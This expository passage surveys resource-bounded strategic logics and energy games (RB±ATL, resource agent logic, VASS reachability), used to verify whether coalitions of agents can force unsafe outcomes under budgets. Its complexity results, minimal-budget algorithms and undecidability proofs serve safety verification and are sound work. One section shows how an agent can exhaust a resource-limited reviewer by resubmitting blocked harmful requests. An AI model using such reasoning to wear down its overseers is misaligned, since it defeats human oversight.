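*Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* (Jurdziński, Lazić and Schmitz, 2015) studies two-player games in which one player must keep every resource at zero or above forever. In one example, the player repeatedly chooses to go left or right. Suppose the opponent always replies in the same way, so that going left changes the balance by (−2, +2) and going right changes it by (+4, −3). Starting from (2, 1), the player goes left to reach (0, 3), right to reach (4, 0), and left again to reach (2, 2). After each of the first two trips, one resource is below its starting level, so the search must continue. After the third, the player has at least as much of both resources as at the start, so the cycle can repeat indefinitely. A complete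 search has to find such a cycle for every way the opponent might reply.

### Why the search always ends

The search always stops, even though the balances can grow without limit. The proof uses Dickson's lemma, by which any infinite sequence of vectors of non-negative integers contains a vector that is less than or equal to a later one in every entry. Mathematicians call an ordering with this property a well-quasi-order.

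We can see why by trying to avoid it. Suppose we start with (2, 2). Every later vector must have an entry below 2, so we continue with (1, 5), (1, 4), (1, 3), (1, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every vector after that needs a first entry of 0, but the second can be as large as we like, so we continue with (0, 100), (0, 99) and so on down to (0, 0). The sequence has to end there, because every vector is at least (0, 0). Choosing a million instead of 100 would make the sequence longer, but it would still end.

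The general proof handles one resource at a time. Any infinite sequence of non-negative whole numbers contains an infinite subsequence that never decreases. We pick such a subsequence for the first resource, then another within it for the second resource, and so on. No resource ever decreases in the sequence that remains.

Every branch of the search is finite. Suppose one were infinite. The model has finitely many states, so some state would occur infinitely often on the branch. Once the search sets a resource to ∞, it stays there, so this happens at most once per resource. After the last such change, Dickson's lemma gives two visits to the repeated state where the earlier balance is less than or equal to the later one. If the balances are equal, the second test rejects the later node and the branch ends. If the later balance is larger, the third test sets another resource to ∞, which contradicts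 the assumption that the last change had already happened. In an "always" search, the same pair of visits ends the branch immediately, with success.

The argument proves that every sequence must end, but it gives no useful estimate of how long one can be. The example shows that a sequence can be very long.

### Asking for the budget

So far, the operator has named a budget and received a yes or a no. For setting limits, it would be more useful to know which budgets are dangerous. *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL* (Alechina, Demri and Logan, 2020) replaces the numbers in the formula with variables, so checking ⟨⟨A^x⟩⟩F unsafe produces a condition on x. In the example, agent 1 can force an unsafe outcome if x₁ ≥ 3 and x₂ ≥ 1, and cannot if x₁ ≤ 2 or x₂ = 0.

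The same variable can appear in several places in a formula, so an operator can ask which budgets let the agents finish their job but not force an accident. These are exactly the budgets x that satisfy ⟨⟨A^x⟩⟩F done ∧ ¬⟨⟨A^x⟩⟩F unsafe. If there are none, limiting resources cannot make this system both useful and safe, and the operator needs another safeguard.

A finite condition can always describe the dangerous budgets, even though there may be infinitely many of them. Since a larger budget never removes an ability, the minimal dangerous budgets, those that would stop being dangerous if any resource were reduced, determine all the others. No minimal budget is less than or equal to another, and Dickson's lemma rules out an infinite sequence of budgets with this property, so there are only finitely many minimal budgets.

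There can be several minimal budgets when one resource can make up for another. Lemke and Bisping (2025), in *Galois Energy Games*, use the example of a researcher who has to bring a colleague ten shots of espresso. With only one cup, the researcher needs ten round trips, which take 20 units of time, but with ten cups one unit is enough. The complete list of minimal budgets, written as (cups, time), is (1, 20), (2, 10), (3, 6), (4, 4), (5, 2) and (10, 1).

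To find the minimal budgets, the 2020 algorithm considers trees that represent successful strategies. Each node holds a state and a balance, no balance is negative, and every branch ends in an unsafe state. There are infinitely many such trees, so the algorithm needs a limit on how large the balances can get. Alechina and colleagues derive one from a theorem by Jurdziński and colleagues about "always" games. If some budget allows the coalition to force the outcome, then some successful tree never contains a balance above

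B = (4 · (number of states + 1) · largest cost)^(2(r + 3)³),

where r is the number of resources. The algorithm tries every budget from zero up to B in each resource and keeps the successful ones that are not larger than another successful one. In the two-agent example, with three states, two resources and a largest cost of 5, B is 80²⁵⁰, a number with 476 digits. As we will see, the minimal budgets in this example contain no number above 5.

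A safety argument should not rely on this limit as it stands. It guarantees a tree within the limit for *some* dangerous budget, but it cannot hold for all of them. A coalition that starts with very little may have to build up a larger stock along the way. If the limit held for every dangerous budget, there would be only exponentially many combinations of state and balance to consider, and the backward algorithm for plain ATL could check a given budget in exponential time. That is impossible, because Alechina and colleagues prove in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* that checking a given budget is 2EXPTIME-hard. A program that considered only trees within the limit could therefore miss a dangerous budget and report it as safe. Jurdziński and colleagues use a far higher limit for games with a given starting budget, and a limit of that kind would probably prevent this error.

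The 2020 paper classifies the problem with unknown budgets as 2EXPTIME-complete, so its algorithm needs doubly exponential time at worst, and no algorithm can avoid such growth on the hardest inputs. Checking a single given budget belongs to the same class, so by this coarse measure finding all the dangerous budgets is no harder than checking one. The growth comes from the number of resources and the number of digits in the largest cost. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and transitions. A model with two resources and thousands of states should therefore be much easier to check than one with ten resources and a few dozen states.

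The fixed-budget search can also find minimal budgets by trial, because RB±ATL allows ∞ as an entry in a budget. For agent 1, the search fails with (∞, 0) and succeeds with (∞, 1), so the agent needs at least one unit of r₂, and some finite amount of r₁ is then enough. Trying 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of r₁ with one unit of r₂ shows that 3 is the smallest amount that works.

### Working out the minimal budgets

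Lemke and Bisping describe a simpler method, which returns to the backward approach of plain ATL. Instead of marking a state as dangerous or not, it keeps a list of minimal dangerous budgets for each state. An unsafe state has the list (0, 0), since the coalition needs nothing more once it is there, and all other lists start empty. Each round then updates every list from the previous round's lists:

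- To find what the coalition needs before a joint action, take what it needs afterwards and add the cost. If the result for a resource is negative, use zero.
- If the outsiders' replies can lead to different states, the coalition must be ready for all of them, so take the largest requirement for each resource. If one of those states has an empty list, the joint action adds nothing.
- Remove every budget that is at least as large as another on the same list.

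The method stops when a round changes nothing. In Lemke and Bisping's games, two players take turns. A coalition's joint action followed by a reply fits this form because the coalition commits first.

For agent 1 alone, γ leads from the middle state to the goal whatever agent 2 does, so the middle state gets (0, 0) + (5, 0) = (5, 0) in the first round. In the second round, α gives the start state (5, 0) + (−2, 1) = (3, 1). In the third round, agent 1 could idle in the middle state. It might then stay there, which requires (5, 0), or return to the start, which requires (3, 1). A budget that covers both must be at least (5, 1), which is larger than the (5, 0) already on the list. The list therefore doesn't change, and (3, 1) is the only minimal dangerous budget at the start.

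The first two rounds are the same for the pair. After that, β is the coalition's own action, and the requirements keep falling:

| Round | Middle state | Start state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | none |
| 2 | (5, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 5 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 6 | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 7 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 8 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 9 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

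In round 3, for instance, β leads from the middle to the start, where the pair needs (3, 1), so the pair needs (3, 1) + (1, −1) = (4, 0) before β. The budget (0, 1) appears in round 8 because the shortest plan that starts with it has eight steps. The method has no equivalent of setting a resource to ∞, and if γ used 500 units, the method would need 998 rounds to reach (0, 1).

Lemke and Bisping used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check their proof that the method stops and gives the right result. The checked proof assumes one lemma, that whichever player can win has a strategy that depends only on the current position and balance. The lemma also means that a coalition with a budget has to remember only its balance. For example, in the middle state, the pair can perform β whenever it has fewer than five units of r₁ and γ whenever it has five or more.

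The finished table is also the more compact evidence for a cannot-force claim. A second program can check it by running one more round on the final table and confirming that nothing changes, without repeating the ten rounds. Lemke and Bisping prove that any table that passes this check covers all the dangerous budgets. A wrong table that passes can therefore only exaggerate the coalition's power, which would at worst cause a false alarm. For the pair with (1000, 0), the second program would run one round on a table with three entries and then confirm that (1000, 0) is not at least (0, 1).

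### Which limits are safe

A budget is safe if it falls short of each minimal dangerous budget in at least one resource. That resource can differ from one minimal budget to the next. In the espresso example, four cups and three units of time are not enough for the researcher, because (5, 2) and (10, 1) require more cups and the other four minimal budgets require more time.

For setting limits, it is convenient to turn the list around and look for the largest safe budgets. *Process Equivalence Problems as Energy Games* (2023) does this for games in which resources only decline, by recording the highest levels at which the defending player still wins. Some of these levels have to be infinite, because a shortage of one resource can make any amount of another harmless. In the two-agent example, the results for the start state are:

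| Coalition | Minimal dangerous budget | Largest safe budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | (3, 1) | (2, ∞) and (∞, 0) |
| Agent 2 | none | (∞, ∞) |
| Both agents | (0, 1) | (∞, 0) |

An operator who worries only about agent 1 can either limit it to two units of r₁ or give it no r₂. The first limit leaves the agent free to use r₂, but it doesn't protect against the two agents acting together, because the pair needs no r₁. The only limit that works against the pair is to give them no r₂, and then r₁ needs no limit.

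These limits apply to the budget the coalition has in the start state. If the agents receive their budget in the middle state instead, the pair needs only (1, 0), a single unit of r₁ and no r₂. An operator who adds to the agents' budget while they are working must therefore check the limit for every state in which they could receive more. Here that would mean giving the pair neither resource, since (0, 1) is dangerous in one state and (1, 0) in the other.

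## How hard the check is

The doubly exponential worst case from the previous section covers models with any number of agents and resources. The check can be much faster with fewer agents or resources, and it takes only polynomial time with one agent and one resource. Alechina and colleagues obtained most of these results in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* by translating budgets into vector addition systems, which computer scientists have studied since the late 1960s.

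### Counters that cannot go below zero

A vector addition system with states (VASS) has a finite set of states, a fixed number of counters that hold whole numbers, and a list of transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another and adds a fixed amount, possibly negative, to each counter. The system cannot take a transition that would make a counter negative.

The two-agent example from the previous sections is a VASS with three states if both agents belong to the coalition. Its counters are r₁ and r₂. Apart from idling, it has three transitions:

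- start to middle (action α) adds (+2, −1)
- middle to start (action β) adds (−1, +1)
- middle to goal (action γ) adds (−5, 0)

Here a positive number means a gain, which is the opposite of the sign convention for action costs. With counters at (0, 1), the system can perform α, but it cannot perform γ immediately afterwards because r₁ would drop from 2 to −3.

The state reachability problem is to decide whether a VASS can get from a given state and counter values to a chosen state, whatever values remain in the counters. This is the right problem for budgets because the coalition's leftover resources don't matter once the system is unsafe.

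State reachability is EXPSPACE-complete. It is hard because the counters may have to go very high. Suppose a system has eleven counters, and transitions that turn one unit in any counter but the last into two units in the next. One unit in the first counter can then become 1,024 units in the last after 1,023 transitions. Richard Lipton's 1976 proof that the problem is EXPSPACE-hard uses a construction that squares the amount at each stage instead of doubling it. Ten stages turn 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴, a 309-digit number, although the system stays small.

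### Letting an opponent choose the branch

In a plain VASS, one party picks every transition. An alternating VASS also has forks, which lead from one state to several without changing the counters, and an opponent picks the branch. A winning plan must work on every branch, so it is a tree rather than a path. The tree starts from the given state and counter values, its counters never go negative, and every branch ends in the target state.

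To translate a game structure with budgets into an alternating VASS, Alechina and colleagues split each step in two:

1. The coalition commits to a joint action. This becomes an ordinary transition that subtracts the action's cost from the counters.
2. The outsiders reply. This becomes a fork with one branch for each possible reply.

The counters start at the budget b. The formula ⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩F unsafe is true exactly when the translated system has a winning tree whose branches all end in unsafe states. The translated system is only polynomially larger than the original model.

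Take agent 1 alone in the example. If it idles in the middle state, the fork has two branches. Agent 2 may idle too, so that the system stays where it is, or it may perform β, which takes the system back to the start. Neither branch changes the counters, because agent 2's resources do not count towards agent 1's budget. (If they did count, forks would have to change counters as well, and the problem can then become undecidable, as the next section explains.)

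Alechina and colleagues also translate in the other direction, turning any alternating VASS into a model with two agents. Agent 1 picks the transitions, and agent 2 picks the branch using two actions that use no resources. If agent 1 idles before it reaches the target, the system enters a dead end. State reachability for alternating VASSs is 2EXPTIME-complete, so checking RB±ATL is 2EXPTIME-complete too, even with only two agents. The complexity class rises once there is any agent outside the coalition, and adding more agents does not raise it further.

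### Agents, resources and complexity classes

*Resource-bounded ATL* (Belardinelli and Demri, 2019) collects the known results and adds the one for a single agent with a single resource. The table covers RB±ATL and RB±ATL*, the second of which allows arbitrary combinations of temporal operators. In the table, "one" and "two or more" refer to the number of agents.

| Number of resources | RB±ATL, two or more | RB±ATL, one | RB±ATL*, two or more | RB±ATL*, one |
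|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed limit | 2EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Fixed, four or more | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or three | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One | P-hard, in PSPACE | P-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

With two or more agents, reducing the number of resources does not bring the complexity of model checking RB±ATL* below 2EXPTIME, because model checking ATL*, which has no resources, is already 2EXPTIME-complete. Stating that a coalition cannot force an unsafe outcome requires only RB±ATL.

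The two entries that give a range were open in 2019. With one resource and several agents, polynomial memory is enough, but nobody had shown whether polynomial time is. With two or three resources, the complexity was between PSPACE and EXPTIME. The 2018 paper by Alechina and colleagues also remarks that one resource already makes the problem NP-hard. (NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with short evidence that a program can check quickly.) But that remark relies on a result about reaching an exact counter value, which is harder than reaching a state, and the 2019 table omits the NP-hardness claim.

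The next two papers were mostly about a different logic. In 2020, Belardinelli and Demri's *Reasoning with a Bounded Number of Resources in ATL+* studied RB±ATL+, which can require a single plan to meet a combination of simple goals. In one of their examples, drones carry one parcel at a time and use one unit of energy per move. Suppose two addresses are each ten moves from the depot. With 20 units, a drone can deliver to either address without recharging, but no single plan delivers to both, because the drone would have to return for the second parcel and make 30 moves in total. The claim that no plan both copies the data and deletes the log has the same form.

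Belardinelli and Demri proved that checking RB±ATL+ is in EXPTIME for any fixed number of resources. For one agent with one resource, it is in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems. *Strategic reasoning with a bounded number of resources* (Belardinelli and Demri, 2021) lowers this to polynomial time for formulas that use a fixed finite set of temporal operators. None of these results closes the two gaps for RB±ATL. Later proofs may have closed them, so it is worth looking for newer work before relying on either of those entries.

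### Why one agent with one resource is easy

With a single resource, any two balances are comparable and a larger one is always at least as good. Every loop either makes a profit or is not worth taking. Belardinelli and Demri use this to show that an agent can reach a target in only two ways. Either it can afford a path that visits no state twice, or it has a plan in three parts:

- an affordable path, again with no repeated state, to the beginning of a loop
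- a profitable loop that the agent can afford to go round once
- any path from the loop to the target, however expensive.

The last path can be expensive because the agent can repeat the loop until it has enough.

In their example, an agent starts with 7 units, gains 4, then uses 7, so it reaches a loop with 4 left. In each round of the loop it uses 3, gains 5 and uses 1, for a net gain of 1. By repeating the loop, it can eventually build up the very large number of units it needs for the step to the target. If it starts with 5 units instead, it reaches the loop with only 2, which is less than the 3 it needs to begin a round, so it never reaches the target.

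An algorithm can look for such plans by building a table of the highest balance the agent can have on reaching each state within one step, two steps and so on, up to the number of states. If a state's highest balance rises as more steps are allowed, a second table that starts from that state shows whether a loop caused the rise. Both tables are small, and high resource consumption only adds digits to their entries.

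With two resources, this no longer works because there may be no single highest balance. An agent that can arrive with either (4, 0) or (2, 1) may need the first balance for some plans and the second for others. A loop can also gain one resource while losing the other, so "profitable" no longer has a clear meaning.

### Assuming that everyone colludes

When an operator checks the coalition of all agents, no opponent is left to respond. Every fork then has only one branch, so the alternating VASS becomes a plain one. Each joint action counts as one action of a single agent, so checking ⟨⟨Agt^b⟩⟩F unsafe is a one-agent problem however many agents the model has. The check takes exponential memory in general, polynomial memory with a fixed number of resources, and polynomial time with one resource.

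The test is conservative. If it passes with the sum of all the agents' budgets, the result also holds for every smaller coalition, as long as agents can idle without using resources. A pass also shows that the outcome cannot happen at all while the agents stay within that sum.

The test can raise false alarms. At the railway crossing, for example, it fails because it assumes that the controller colludes and lets the train in. The test is useful only for systems where a shortage of resources, rather than a guard, prevents the accident.

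A variant that sometimes raises fewer alarms lets the coalition choose the outsiders' replies but ignores whatever the outsiders consume or produce. If a coalition can force an outcome, at least one run within its budget reaches that outcome, so showing that no such run exists proves that the coalition cannot force it. This variant does not need a free idle action and is still a plain VASS problem.

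Agent 1 is safe with a budget of (2, 1), because its only minimal dangerous budget is (3, 1). The test with all agents pooling their resources still raises an alarm, since the pair needs only (0, 1). In the variant, agent 1 performs α and reaches the middle state with (4, 0). Agent 2 may then take the system back to the start, but agent 1 has no r₂ left for another α and too few resources for γ. No run reaches the goal, so the variant confirms that the budget is safe. With (2, 2), agent 1 could perform α twice and end up with 6 units of r₁, so the variant would raise a false alarm too. The full check, with agent 2 as an opponent, is needed only when both tests raise an alarm.

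Operators can also merge several resources into one. Belardinelli and Demri note that the one-resource result covers resources that agents can convert into money. Merging still works as a conservative test when agents cannot convert them. Operators assign each resource a fixed price, which may be zero, and track only the total value of the coalition's balance. If no resource goes below zero, neither does the total, so every plan within the original budget is also within the merged one. A proof that the coalition cannot force the outcome with the merged budget therefore also holds for the original budget. If the resources are merged and everyone colludes, the whole check takes polynomial time.

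For example, the pair with 1,000 units of r₁ and no r₂ cannot reach the goal. Giving r₁ a weight of 0 and r₂ a weight of 1 proves this, because α then requires one weighted unit and the pair has none. If both weights are 1, the pair appears to have 1,000 units it can use for anything, and the test raises a false alarm. Badly chosen weights can never produce a false proof, so an operator can try many sets and needs only one that works.

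### Cheaper checks that keep the opponent

If safety depends on guards, the agents outside the coalition have to stay in the model as opponents. Restricting the resources can still make the check feasible.

If actions can only consume resources, balances never rise. A budget of 100 units for each of three resources therefore allows about a million different balances, and the backward algorithm for plain ATL can run on every pair of state and balance. Della Monica and colleagues report a running time of O(|φ|^(2r+1) · |M|) for RB-ATL, the consumption-only logic, where |φ| is the length of the formula, r the number of resources and |M| the size of the model. This is polynomial for fixed r, but the exponent grows with r. With ten resources, a budget of 100 units each allows about 10²⁰ balances.

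A fixed cap on the total amount of resources in the system has a similar effect, even if agents can produce resources. Alechina and colleagues note that the algorithm for priced RB-ATL, which has such a cap, runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. The running time is exponential in the number of resources and in the number of digits in the bounds.

*Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (Alechina and Logan, 2018) assumes that every action consumes at least one unit of one particular resource, which no action produces. This resource could be time, the charge in a battery that nobody can recharge, as in some sensor networks, or the propellant of a group of satellites. Agents may still produce other resources without limit.

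If a coalition member has k units of the diminishing resource, no run within the budget has more than k steps, so the search stops at depth k and needs no loop tests. The search takes at most on the order of |φ| · |M|^k steps, and it uses polynomial memory if we count a budget of 1,000 as an input of length 1,000 rather than four digits. The free idle action must be removed, because waiting also takes time. This logic gives each agent its own allocation, which suits time better than a pooled budget does.

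With a model of size 1,000 and 20 steps, the time bound is already 10⁶⁰. But the search would reach the same states and balances repeatedly. No balance can exceed its starting level plus k times the most the coalition can produce in one step, so a program could store its results in a table of states and balances, as in the case without production. Alechina and Logan also mention that a more efficient method is possible, along the lines of priced RB-ATL.

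A deadline can make a system safer as well as easier to check. In the version of the two-agent example where γ requires 500 units, the pair can force the goal with a budget of (0, 1), but doing so takes 998 steps. With a deadline of 900 steps, that budget is safe.

**Few resources and small numbers.** For an alternating VASS with a given starting budget, Belardinelli and Demri quote a time bound of

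(|Q| · W)^(2^O(r · log(r + p))) + O(r · log ‖b‖),

where |Q| is the number of states in the alternating VASS, W the largest change to a counter, r the number of resources and ‖b‖ the largest number in the budget. The number p measures how complicated the goal is, and two is enough for reaching an unsafe state. The number of resources is in the exponent of an exponent, which is where the doubly exponential growth comes from. For a fixed r, the time is polynomial in W but still exponential in the number of digits in W, which is why the table says EXPTIME and not P. The size of the budget hardly matters.

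Measuring resources in coarse units therefore makes the check easier. Counting in dollars instead of cents, for example, makes W about a hundred times smaller. To avoid underestimating the coalition, the modeller should round the costs of its actions down and its income and budget up. Actions that cost less than a dollar then become free, which may cause false alarms.

### Large models with short descriptions

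All of these results give complexity in terms of the size of a model that lists every state and transition. People instead describe large systems with variables and rules for changing them, and n yes-or-no variables give up to 2ⁿ states. Five agents with ten such variables each can have about 10¹⁵ joint states, although the description may fit on a few pages. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states may therefore take time exponential in the length of the description.

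Compact system descriptions make the check harder even for logics without budgets. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge studied a compact language modelled on the input of an existing tool, and showed that checking plain ATL in that language goes from polynomial time to EXPTIME-complete (cited in He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026, *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*).

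The new results of He and colleagues from October 2026 concern agents that see only part of the state and base their choices on what they currently see. The table compares the two ways of measuring the input. Strategy logic, in the last row, is a richer language whose formulas can name strategies and assign them to agents.

| Logic | What agents see | Every state listed | Compact description |
|---|---|---|---|
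| Coalition logic | Everything | In P | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | Everything | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL | Part of the state | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL* | Part of the state | PSPACE | P^NEXP-complete |
| Strategy logic with knowledge | Part of the state | PSPACE | AEXP(poly)-complete |

NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. Its "yes" answers have evidence that may be exponentially long and takes exponential time to check. P^NEXP contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) lies between P^NEXP and EXPSPACE. The two P^NEXP entries correct a published result by Huang, Chen and Su, which placed both problems in NEXP. The difference matters for safety claims, which say that a coalition cannot force an outcome. An explicit strategy is natural evidence that a coalition *can* force an outcome, but membership in NEXP does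 not guarantee comparable evidence that it cannot.

None of these logics has budgets, but for RB±ATL with full information, the time bound above also gives upper bounds for compact descriptions. The number of states appears only in the base of the power, so the total remains doubly exponential even when that number is exponential in the size of the description. The general problem therefore stays in 2EXPTIME. With a fixed number of resources, it stays in EXPTIME, which is no worse than plain ATL on the same descriptions.

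Growth in the number of states most affects the cases that looked easy. The test in which everyone colludes over a single resource takes polynomial time in the number of states, but with fifty variables that number may be 10¹⁵, and each further agent with ten variables multiplies it by 1,024. For models with many agents, merging similar states before the check may therefore reduce computing time more than restricting resources does, provided that the merged model never understates what the coalition can do.

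## When the other agents have limited resources too

RB±ATL places no resource limits on agents outside the coalition, so a claim that the coalition cannot force an outcome can be true in the model and false in reality if it relies on a guard that lacks the resources to make every block.

Suppose an agent can submit a harmful request, and a reviewer sees each request before it runs. The reviewer can block the request, which uses one unit of the reviewer's budget, or let it through, which makes the system unsafe. After a block, the agent can submit another request.

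If blocking uses no resources, the reviewer can block every request, and no budget lets the agent force the unsafe outcome. If each block uses one unit and the reviewer has two, it can block the first two requests but not the third, so the agent can force the unsafe outcome by continuing to ask. If each request also uses one unit of the agent's budget, the agent's minimal dangerous budget is 3.

Checking the guards' formula, ⟨⟨reviewer^2⟩⟩G ¬unsafe, avoids this error because it limits the reviewer's resources but not the agent's. If the formula is true, the reviewer can keep the system safe within its budget whatever the agent does, so the cannot-force claim holds for every budget the agent might have. Here the formula is false, which is a correct warning if the agent's budget covers three requests but a false alarm if it covers only two. An exact answer has to take both budgets into account.

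Sometimes simple arithmetic shows that a reviewer has enough resources to block every request. Suppose the coalition cannot produce resources, and each request uses at least one unit. If it starts with 50 units, it can make at most 50 requests. A reviewer with enough resources to block 50 requests will never run out, so the resources it uses for blocking can safely be ignored. But if the coalition has a loop of actions that produces more resources than it uses, it can make any number of requests, and no finite reserve is large enough.

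### A logic that charges both sides

Resource agent logic (RAL) can apply resource limits to any set of agents. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^η_B F unsafe means that coalition A can force the unsafe outcome when the agents in A and B must all supply the resources their actions use. The endowment η lists how much of each resource every agent holds at the start. Agents outside A and B still act without using resources. Each agent can use only its own resources here.

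When the reviewer is in B and has an endowment of two units, the formula for the requesting agent is true if that agent starts with three units and false if it starts with two.

A second operator, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^↓_B, starts from whatever the agents have left at that point instead of a new endowment, so it can express plans with several stages. For example, *The virtues of idleness* by Alechina and colleagues gives the formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩^η F(rob ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩^↓F escape), which means that agents 1 and 2 can rob a bank together, and agent 1 can then escape alone with its remaining resources.

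The robot from the same paper, which needed 4 or 5 units of energy depending on whether it could start its second task with a fresh unit, also shows the effect of charging the opponent. The robot wants to reach its sending position and stay there forever. Its opponent is the environment:

- Moving uses 2 units of the robot's energy. One move is enough, unless the environment obstructs it at the same moment. The robot then has to move a second time.
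- Obstructing uses 1 unit of the environment's energy and is possible only at the start.
- Once in position, the robot can send data for 1 unit, recharge 1 unit and repeat this forever. If it idles, it slides back to the start.

The least energy with which the robot is sure to succeed depends on both features of the logic:

| Energy for staying in position | Environment has no energy | Environment acts for free |
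|---|---|---|
| Whatever the robot has left | 3 | 5 |
| One fresh unit | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the robot's success is the unsafe outcome. The robot needs 3 units of energy to succeed if the environment has none, and 5 if the environment has one or more, because the environment has only one chance to obstruct. A robot with 4 units would therefore appear harmless in a model where the environment needs no energy to act, even though it can succeed once the environment's energy has run out.

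### Why no algorithm can check every such formula

Limiting the resources of both the coalition and the other agents makes model checking undecidable in general. Bulling and Farwer gave the basic proof, and Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, in *On the Boundary of (Un)decidability* (2015), extended it to models in which every agent can idle without using resources. Partial information can also make ATL undecidable, but it isn't the cause here because both agents in the proof see the whole state.

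The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory consists of its current state and two whole numbers, called counters. At each step, the machine can test whether each counter is zero but cannot read its exact value. It then moves to a new state and changes each counter by −1, 0 or +1. Given enough time and suitably coded input, the machine can still carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

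The task is to build a game that agent 1 can win exactly if a given machine eventually halts. The game has two resources, r₁ and r₂, and agent 1's holdings represent the two counters. Agent 1 simulates the machine, and agent 2 tries to catch it cheating. Both start with nothing. Each step of the machine takes three steps in the game:

1. **Agent 1 declares which counters are zero.** Its action uses one unit of each resource whose counter it declares to be non-zero. It therefore cannot declare an empty counter non-zero, because it could not pay.
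2. **Agent 2 may test the declaration.** For each counter that agent 1 declared to be zero, agent 2 has a test action that uses one unit of that resource from agent 2's own holdings. A test leads to a fail state, from which the system never reaches "halt". If agent 2 does not test, agent 1's next action returns the units from the first step and changes its holdings as the machine would change its counters.
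3. **Agent 2 copies the change.** It adds or removes the same amounts from its own holdings, so that both agents hold the same amounts again.

Neither agent gains by idling. If agent 1 idles instead of continuing the simulation, the system enters a loop that never reaches "halt". If agent 2 idles instead of copying, the system moves to a state that counts as "halt", and agent 1 wins.

For example, a machine might raise its first counter to 1, lower it to 0, and halt when both counters are zero. After the first step, each agent holds one unit of r₁. If agent 1 tries to halt early by declaring both counters zero, agent 2 spends its unit on the test and agent 1 loses. If agent 1 correctly declares the first counter non-zero, agent 2 can test only the second counter, which requires r₂, and it has none. Agent 1 then lowers the first counter and agent 2 copies the change. Neither agent has any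 units left, so agent 1 can safely declare both counters zero and halt.

The test works because agent 2 needs resources to run it. A lack of resources can stop an action, so it is easy to build a model in which an agent can proceed only if a counter is at least 1. It is much harder to make an agent's success depend on a counter being exactly 0. Here agent 1 can safely declare that a counter is zero only if agent 2 lacks the resources to run the test, which happens exactly when the counter is zero. In RB±ATL, agent 2 would need no resources to run the test, so it could defeat every declaration of zero, true or false.

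If the machine halts, agent 1 wins by simulating it correctly, since agent 2 never has enough resources to run a test. Conversely, if agent 1 has a winning strategy, it must also work against an agent 2 that always copies correctly and tests whenever it can. The strategy therefore never makes a false declaration, and the run it produces is a real halting computation of the machine. So the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩^0_{1,2} F halt is true exactly if the machine halts.

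An algorithm that could check all such formulas could therefore tell us whether any given computer program eventually stops. We would translate the program into a two-counter machine, build the game and check the formula. But no algorithm can determine this for every program. If one could, we could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the algorithm predicts that it stops and stopping if the algorithm predicts that it runs forever. The algorithm would then be wrong about this program.

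Confirming safety is harder than finding dangers. If a coalition can force an unsafe outcome, it has a plan that always succeeds within some finite number of steps, so a program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one. But no program can confirm every true claim that a coalition cannot force an unsafe outcome. If one could, running it alongside the search for plans would settle every case, which is impossible. Many individual safety claims can still be proved, but any given method will miss some true ones.

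The search for RB±ATL no longer works here because it assumes that a coalition is better off when it returns to the same state with more resources. If the reviewer also has more resources than before, the coalition may be worse off. The reviewer's resources can keep growing along a path without the coalition ever returning to a state on terms at least as good as before, so Dickson's lemma no longer guarantees that the search ends.

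Alechina and colleagues prove that the verification problem remains undecidable even with a single resource and four agents. In their proof, two agents hold one counter each, and the other two run the tests.

### Three conditions for a decidable check

RB±ATL is decidable only with all three of its restrictions: only the coalition's resources are limited, each nested goal starts with a fresh budget, and every agent can idle without using resources. The two-counter proof shows that dropping the first restriction makes the logic undecidable, and similar proofs cover the other two.

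**Without fresh budgets**, a single agent and two resources are enough. The agent simulates the machine alone, and the formula itself runs the tests:

⟨⟨1⟩⟩^0 ((¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩^↓X fail) U halt)

This means the agent can reach "halt" without passing through a state where its remaining resources would let it reach the fail state in one step. The fail state is one step away only if the agent has declared a counter zero while still holding a unit of the corresponding resource. The negated part of the formula therefore serves the same purpose as agent 2.

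**Without a free idle action**, an agent can get stuck because it lacks the resources for any action. Only infinite runs count in the logic, so a run that gets stuck does not count. The proof uses this. After agent 1 declares a counter zero, agent 2 may challenge it to perform an action that uses one unit of the resource. If the declaration was true, agent 1 has no unit to use, so the run gets stuck and does not count. If the declaration was false, agent 1 has to perform the action, and the system enters an error state. With a free idle action, an honest agent 1 would idle after the challenge instead of getting stuck. That run would count, and it would never reach "halt". Agent 2 could then defeat honest simulations too, so the game would no longer represent the machine.

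Fresh budgets are unnecessary in the positive fragment of RAL, the decidable part mentioned earlier that allows no strategy operator under a negation. Whenever the search for the first goal reaches a state where the second goal might be achievable, the algorithm starts a nested search from that state with the remaining resources.

For the robot with 5 units, the first search finds that an unobstructed move leaves it in position with 3 units. If the first move is obstructed, the robot moves again and is in position with 1. From there, the second search finds that the robot can send data, which leaves 0, and recharge, which returns it to 1 in the same state. The robot can repeat this forever, so the check succeeds. With 4 units, an obstructed robot arrives with 0, cannot send, and slides back to the start.

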